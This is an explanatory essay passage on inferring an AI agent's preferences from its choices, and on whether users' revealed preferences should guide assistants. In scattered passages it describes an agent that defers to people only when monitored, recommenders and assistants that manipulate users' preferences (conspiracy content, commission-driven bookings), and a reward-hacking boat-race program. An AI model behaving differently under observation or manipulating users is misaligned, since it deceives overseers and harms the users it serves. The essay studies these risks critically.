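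Suleymanov proves that the odds between some pair of options must change in this way unless the agent always follows the same set of scores or the two sets are proportional. An observer who has also seen Ines's own choices can use the change to calculate α. Her choices reveal her scores. Subtracting α times her probabilities from the observed ones leaves the part due to the assistant's own scores, in which the odds of train against flight must be the same on both menus:

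(5/12 − 4α/6) / (2/12 − α/6) = (13/20 − 4α/5) / (7/20 − α/5).

Cross-multiplying cancels the α² terms and leaves α = 1/2 as the only solution. The remainders on the full menu are then in the ratio 1 to 1 to 4, which gives the assistant's scores. The same method works for any two menus on which the odds differ.

In one of Suleymanov's examples, an agent picks each of three options a third of the time, as if it were indifferent, but the calculation shows that it follows the person half the time and an opposite ranking the other half.

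However, if the assistant's choice probabilities match Ines's on every menu, the observer can't tell whether it shares her preferences or has different ones but always defers to her. If the assistant later became less compliant, it would still serve her well in the first case, but might not in the second.

### When only the agent's choices are visible

Often an observer has only the assistant's bookings, perhaps because Ines has stopped making her own. If α is 3/4, the assistant follows one set of scores three times out of four and another set the rest of the time. The bookings would be the same whichever set was Ines's. The observer can measure how much the two sets disagree, but cannot tell whether the assistant usually follows Ines's scores or its own.

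Recovering even the unlabelled scores takes more data. Suleymanov's method needs at least four options. It starts with a guess at the ratio of y's score to x's in one of the two sets of scores, where x and y are any two of the options. If the guess is right, the way the agent's choices depart from that ratio on each menu depends on the total of the other set of scores on that menu. The total for x, y, z and t plus the total for x and y must equal the total for x, y and z plus the total for x, y and t. This condition gives a cubic equation whose solutions include the correct ratio for each set of scores and usually one false ratio.

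The observer can eliminate the false solution because α must be the same for every option. In Suleymanov's example, the solutions for one option are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. Using 2 and 0.8 gives an α of 3/4 or 1/4, which is consistent with the other options. Any pair that includes 1.34 gives an α that is either inconsistent with the other options or outside the range from 0 to 1. The method could not recover the scores in the train, flight and coach example, because there are only three trips and because its last step, grouping the ratios that belong to the same set of scores, fails when α is exactly one half.

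Suleymanov also suggests comparing an agent's compliance in a laboratory with its compliance in ordinary use, because a sophisticated agent might defer to people only when it is monitored. The laboratory data would also help with the labels, because an observer who already knew Ines's scores could tell which set in the later bookings was hers, provided her scores had not changed.

### An agent that misreads the menu

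An agent can also book the wrong trip because it misunderstands what is on offer. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) give the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization and gets one from a political science journal. Their agent has a strict ranking, but applies it to the options it thinks are on the menu. They assume only *monotonicity*: if the agent thinks an option is on a menu, it still thinks so after more options are added.

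Under this assumption, some recommendations reveal the agent's ranking. If the agent recommends the flight from a small menu, it must have read that menu as including the flight, and it must read any larger menu containing the small one the same way. If it then recommends the train from the larger menu, it ranks the train above the flight. Kops and Tsakas prove that a ranking and a monotonic reading can explain all of an agent's recommendations if and only if such comparisons never form a cycle, a condition they call *No Shifted Cycles*.

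For example, Rubinstein and Salant's robot picks the train when offered the train and the flight, but picks the flight once the coach is added. If it also picks the train when only the train is on sale, and the flight when only the flight is, these choices rank the train above the flight and the flight above the train, so a monotonic misreading of the menu cannot explain them.

Many recommendations pass the test without revealing the whole ranking. Ines likes the train best, then the flight, then the overnight coach. In American English, "coach" can also mean an economy seat on a plane. Suppose the assistant understands it that way and mistakes the overnight coach for the flight.

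| Trips on sale | Trips the assistant thinks are on sale | It recommends | Ines would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Train | Train | Train |
| Flight | Flight | Flight | Flight |
| Coach | Flight | Flight | Coach |
| Train, flight | Train, flight | Train | Train |
| Train, coach | Train, flight | Train | Train |
| Flight, coach | Flight | Flight | Flight |
| All three | Train, flight | Train | Train |

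The assistant recommends what Ines would choose from every menu with at least two trips. But these recommendations show only that it ranks the train above the flight. It might rank overnight coaches first without ever recommending them, because it doesn't recognize when one is on sale. If its developers taught it what "coach" means, it would start recommending the coach whenever one was available. Kops and Tsakas see better training as the way to fix misreadings, but here it would make the recommendations worse for Ines.

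The problem shows up only on the menu with just the coach, which a tester might skip because there seems to be nothing to choose. If the assistant had recommended the only trip on each one-trip menu, monotonicity would ensure that it also noticed every trip on the larger menus. Its recommendations would then reveal its full ranking, which the tester could compare with Ines's.

Kops and Tsakas also consider a stricter condition, under which the agent perceives one menu as containing another only when it does. The agent can still misread a menu, but only by consistently mistaking each option for a different one. An observer can work out the agent's ranking and which option it mistakes for which, but the agent may still recommend trips that are not on sale.

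### Applying the models to real agents

Neither Suleymanov nor Kops and Tsakas tested their model on a real agent, and existing agents may not fit either one. Suleymanov's method attributes every change in odds to a mixture of two fixed sets of scores. But Buchanan and Foster found that language models violate the constant-ratio condition even when they are not acting for anyone, so an observer could mistake ordinary sensitivity to the menu for a second set of scores.

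The presentation of the options could cause similar problems. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) cites experiments in which nudges influenced AI agents significantly more than people. Compliance may also vary from menu to menu, for instance if the assistant follows Ines when her instructions are clear but uses its own scores when they are vague. An analyst with choices from many menus could detect some of these problems, because under Suleymanov's model α must be the same whichever pair of menus it is calculated from.

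Kops and Tsakas assume that the agent always gives the same recommendation from the same menu, whereas language models often choose partly at random. Monotonicity may also fail, because an agent that notices a trip in a list of three could overlook it in a list of three hundred.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an application. It had language models make 240 choices between hotel rooms for a user, and used these choices to estimate how much each model would pay for features such as a harbour view or free cancellation. Several smaller models gave unusable results because they kept picking the first room or seemed to prefer higher prices. For the larger models, the estimated amounts were generally higher than those for guests in an earlier study of the same features. The amounts rose when these models were told that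 the user was on a business trip or had chosen expensive rooms before, and fell when they were told that the user was a student or had chosen cheap rooms.

So the models had default preferences, and information about the user changed them in the expected direction. But Reusens and colleagues fitted a single set of weights in each setting, and those weights cannot separate the user's preferences from the model's own. Their data would not allow Suleymanov's calculation either, because every menu had two rooms and the calculation relies on how the odds change when options are added or removed.

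In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) also compared more than match rates, because two choosers can make similar decisions for different reasons. They fitted the same model of time use to survey data from 4,307 Americans and to language models' answers for people with the same characteristics, then compared the fitted weights. On average, the weights fitted to Claude 3.7's answers were closest to people's, and those fitted to Qwen 2.5's were furthest away. The comparison was between groups, so it doesn't show whether an agent follows one particular person.

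A direct test of either theory would need choices by both a person and the agent acting for them, from overlapping menus of different sizes. For Kops and Tsakas's model, these should include menus with only one option. Testers would also need to shuffle the order of the options so that they did not mistake a habit of picking the first one for a preference.

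## Whether orderings inferred from choices should guide an artificial agent

Even if testers established that an assistant had learned Ines's ordering and always followed it, they would not know whether it should. The claim that an agent acting for her ought to satisfy her preferences goes beyond the claim that her choices are evidence of them. A doctor can learn from a patient's shopping that he prefers smoking to quitting without concluding that she should buy his cigarettes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, appeals here to the distinction between facts and values. People's choices may be mistaken, so studying them cannot by itself establish what an AI system ought to do.

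### The case for relying on choices

One argument for following people's choices is that doing so respects their judgement. If Ines keeps booking the 6:00 flight, an assistant that books a later one for her own good replaces her judgement with its maker's, even though she knows more about her life and has to live with the result. Another argument is that choices can be observed. Gabriel, a critic of the approach, grants that an agent could use them to respond sensibly in real time, and that economists have studied the method thoroughly.

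The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave a well-known defence in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They hold that economic theories are about choices, so brain scans and happiness questionnaires cannot refute them. On this view, when economists call someone better off, they mean only that she would choose her new situation over the old one. They don't claim that people's choices make them happy, and they don't think economists should act as therapists who improve people's goals. This view avoids doubtful claims about minds, but it gives an assistant no reason to follow Ines's choices, because saying that she will be better off means only that she will have what she would choose.

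Philosophers have defended the behavioural reading on other grounds. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, lists advantages that Thoma sees in it, including that it applies to any chooser, whatever process produces the choices. Critics object that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that bringing many facts under one pattern can explain them. In *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2024), she adds that preferences understood this way can explain choices causally, for example when many different underlying processes could realize the preferences.

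Beck answers that a mental state defined by its causal role is just as general and more informative. He uses Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee on most days but tea before important meetings, to stay calm. Someone who had seen her only on ordinary days could fit her choices perfectly by ranking coffee first. That ranking is a correct summary of those days but a wrong account of what produces her choices, and an assistant that relied on it would order coffee before her next important meeting.

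These philosophers disagree about what economists should mean by "preference". Even if Thoma and Vredenburgh are right about that, it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to satisfy the preferences they describe.

### Commitment

Sen attacked the link between choice and welfare in *Rational Fools* (1977). He distinguished *sympathy*, in which another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from *commitment*, in which you act because you think something is wrong, even if doing so makes you worse off. Suppose Ines takes the train to Milan because she thinks flying is wrong, although the flight would suit her better in every other way. An observer who inferred from her choice that the train was better for her would be mistaken.

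An assistant that understood Ines's welfare perfectly and booked the flight would also make a mistake, since she had decided against flying. Commitment is therefore a reason not to treat choices as a measure of welfare, but it can also be a reason to follow them. Sen complained that economists use one ordering to represent a person's interests, her idea of what should be done and her actual behaviour. He suggested that people also rank their rankings. Ines might rank trips by comfort and also by conscience, and think it better to act on the second ranking.

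The philosopher Daniel Hausman keeps a single ordering but defines preferences as *total comparative evaluations*, which take every relevant consideration into account. Ines's objection to flying is then part of her preference for the train. Beck notes that this definition leaves no room for choosing against one's preferences. Hausman accepts that preferences in this sense need not track welfare, and he treats them as evidence of what benefits people only when those people are well informed, judge well and have their own benefit in mind. An assistant that had Ines's total evaluations would predict her decisions well, but those evaluations might not show what was good for her.

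### What people engage with and what they endorse

Social media feeds use behaviour to choose what to show people, at a very large scale. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these.

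Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site when they had the algorithmic feed. But users rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it selected were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore no worse a guide than recency across all topics, and it failed most clearly in politics.

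Part of the problem is that engagement doesn't reveal the preference that matters, which is whether a user wants to see a tweet at all. Someone who replies angrily to a tweet has chosen to reply instead of scrolling past, but the feed never gave her a choice about seeing it.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it held fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed at about the same level. What people endorse on reflection can therefore include hearing mostly from their own side. However, the feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per user, and the algorithm had picked around half of them. By contrast, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026)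 found that feeds young adults curated themselves gave them about as much exposure to opposing views as the engagement-maximizing feed did. The two kinds of feed still differed so much that a random ordering would have been closer to the engagement-maximizing feed than the self-curated feeds were.

### Gabriel's objections

Gabriel has broader objections to aligning AI with revealed preferences. A practical one is that people reveal preferences only about situations they face, so an agent learns little about emergencies, where its decisions may matter most. His other objections would apply even if the agent had inferred the ordering perfectly.

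People sometimes prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or a wish to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how others live, and some want others to suffer. Finally, people adapt their preferences to what they can get. If Ines has never been able to afford anything but the coach, she may have stopped wanting anything better, and an assistant that learned from her bookings would keep booking the coach after her income rose.

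A defender of choice can justify some choices that harm the chooser, since competent adults may reasonably take risks that others would avoid. But an assistant can respect Ines's decisions about her own life without helping her hurt someone else. Adaptation is the hardest case for an assistant to detect, because Ines might sincerely say that the coach suits her.

### Stated, informed and idealized preferences

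Asking Ines what she wants at least lets her disown a habit. But an agent can follow instructions too literally. Gabriel mentions King Midas, and a program that was supposed to win a boat race but circled endlessly because that scored more points. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they chose between options, rated them or priced them. Whoever writes the assistant's questions therefore has some influence over the ordering it learns.

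An assistant could instead aim for *informed* preferences, meaning what Ines would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. If she asked for the train without knowing about a strike, the assistant would book something else. This corrects many mistakes, but somebody has to decide which facts and reasoning count. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such corrections always bring in values from outside the preferences. The same is true when economists set aside choices made under addiction or confusion, as Bernheim and Rangel's method allows. Better information also doesn't improve a person's aims. As Gabriel notes, following David Hume, someone can be fully informed, reason perfectly well and still want to harm others.

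Some philosophers therefore idealize a person's aims as well. In Gabriel's example, they would call it irrational to devote one's life to counting blades of grass at the expense of health and friends. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. These proposals could exclude cruel or worthless aims, but people disagree about which aims reason excludes. An idealized Ines also doesn't exist to be consulted, so an assistant that served her would be following its designers' model of her. The real Ines could not correct that model by disagreeing with it, because her disagreement might be one of the errors the idealization was meant to remove.

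Gabriel also considers having AI serve people's objective interests, such as health, security and relationships. Such an AI would not help people harm themselves, but it might help them steal, since stealing can be in someone's interest. He concludes that AI should follow moral principles, which can combine several of these aims. For example, an assistant might do what its user asks unless this would harm someone else. Because people disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way to select the principles.

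### Norms for the assistant's role

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that alignment should not start from preferences. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons and values from which the person constructed it. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. If Ines cannot weigh her conscience against a day of her time, the second step leaves the train and the flight unranked. An assistant that knew her reasons might be able to rank a new night train, which it could not do from her final ranking alone.

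The paper proposes aligning an AI system with norms suited to its role. A good assistant would remain uncertain about what its user wants, give her information about hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and refuse to harm others. It would still have to learn her preferences, but the norms would determine how it used them. The paper points out that developers already do something similar when they ask raters whether a reply is helpful or harmless, since the raters apply a standard rather than report what they want for themselves.

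Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learned score can be adequate for narrow tasks, and they give travel planning as an example. People booking a trip can usually trade time against comfort, so the criticism applies less to Ines's booking assistant than to one that also managed her money, diet and friendships for years.

Someone also has to write the role-based norms, and a company that earned commission might write lenient ones, so the paper proposes that everyone affected negotiate them. A defender of preferences could reply that the norms are justified only because people would prefer assistants to follow them. That may be true, but these would be preferences formed on reflection about how assistants should behave, and nobody could infer them from a booking log.

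### An assistant that stays uncertain

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as its main evidence of them.

A machine that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to defer to them. Suppose the assistant finds a cheap, non-refundable fare. It thinks there is a 70% chance that booking it would be worth €40 to Ines and a 30% chance that it would leave her the equivalent of €60 worse off. Booking at once is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = €10 on average. If the assistant asks first and she always answers correctly, it books only in the good case, which is worth 0.7 × 40 = €28 on average. It should therefore ask unless the interruption would cost her more than the difference of €18. Russell and his colleagues used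 similar reasoning to explain why an uncertain machine would let people switch it off.

The argument depends on how reliable her answers are. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e* in either case, asking is worth 28 − 46*e*. If she is wrong more than about 39% of the time, the assistant expects to do better by booking without asking. It also has no reason to ask if it is already certain, even if its belief is false.

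Russell's proposal is a good reply to the complaint that an agent might act too confidently on a badly inferred ordering. It helps less with working out what a person's behaviour is evidence of, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors. It also assumes that there is a settled fact about what Ines prefers, which the assistant is uncertain about.

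### Preferences that the agent changes

That assumption fails if the agent's own actions change what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly.

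In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but seeing them changes his rating to +100. A recommender that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so over three or more steps it gets the highest total by converting him. More data would not help, because the recommender already has both of Bob's exact rankings. It should never show him conspiracy theories according to his first ranking, but always should according to his second. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have.

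They compare eight goals that designers could give such a system.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old views or make the person miserable later |
| The one the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person's preferences improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
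| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| A single one that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every one the person could have, each of which must favour the system over inaction | May permit only doing nothing |

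Sticking to the original ordering can also give the system a reason to change someone, even though it seems the safest of these options. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into a life he then hated and keep him there.

The rankings alone cannot show which influence is acceptable. If the recommender had offered Bob piano lessons, which he disliked at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, but many people would be glad that the recommender persisted. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best policy will cover every case, but they are cautiously hopeful because people without such a definition manage to help friends whose preferences change.

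Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard adapted from Thornley's shutdown proposal. The assistant would have preferential gaps between different series of instructions, instead of between different shutdown times, and so would have no reason to steer its user towards instructions that were easier to satisfy. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. Kanwal and Tran would control influence directly, allowing only changes that people endorse on reflection and that do not result from manipulation, but somebody would still have to judge whether a particular change met that standard.

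Such changes can be hard to notice. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often come to like an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Suppose Ines had no firm view about coaches, and her assistant kept suggesting them because they paid the highest commission. After accepting a few times, she might come to prefer them. A tester who then compared the assistant's bookings with her own choices would find that they matched.
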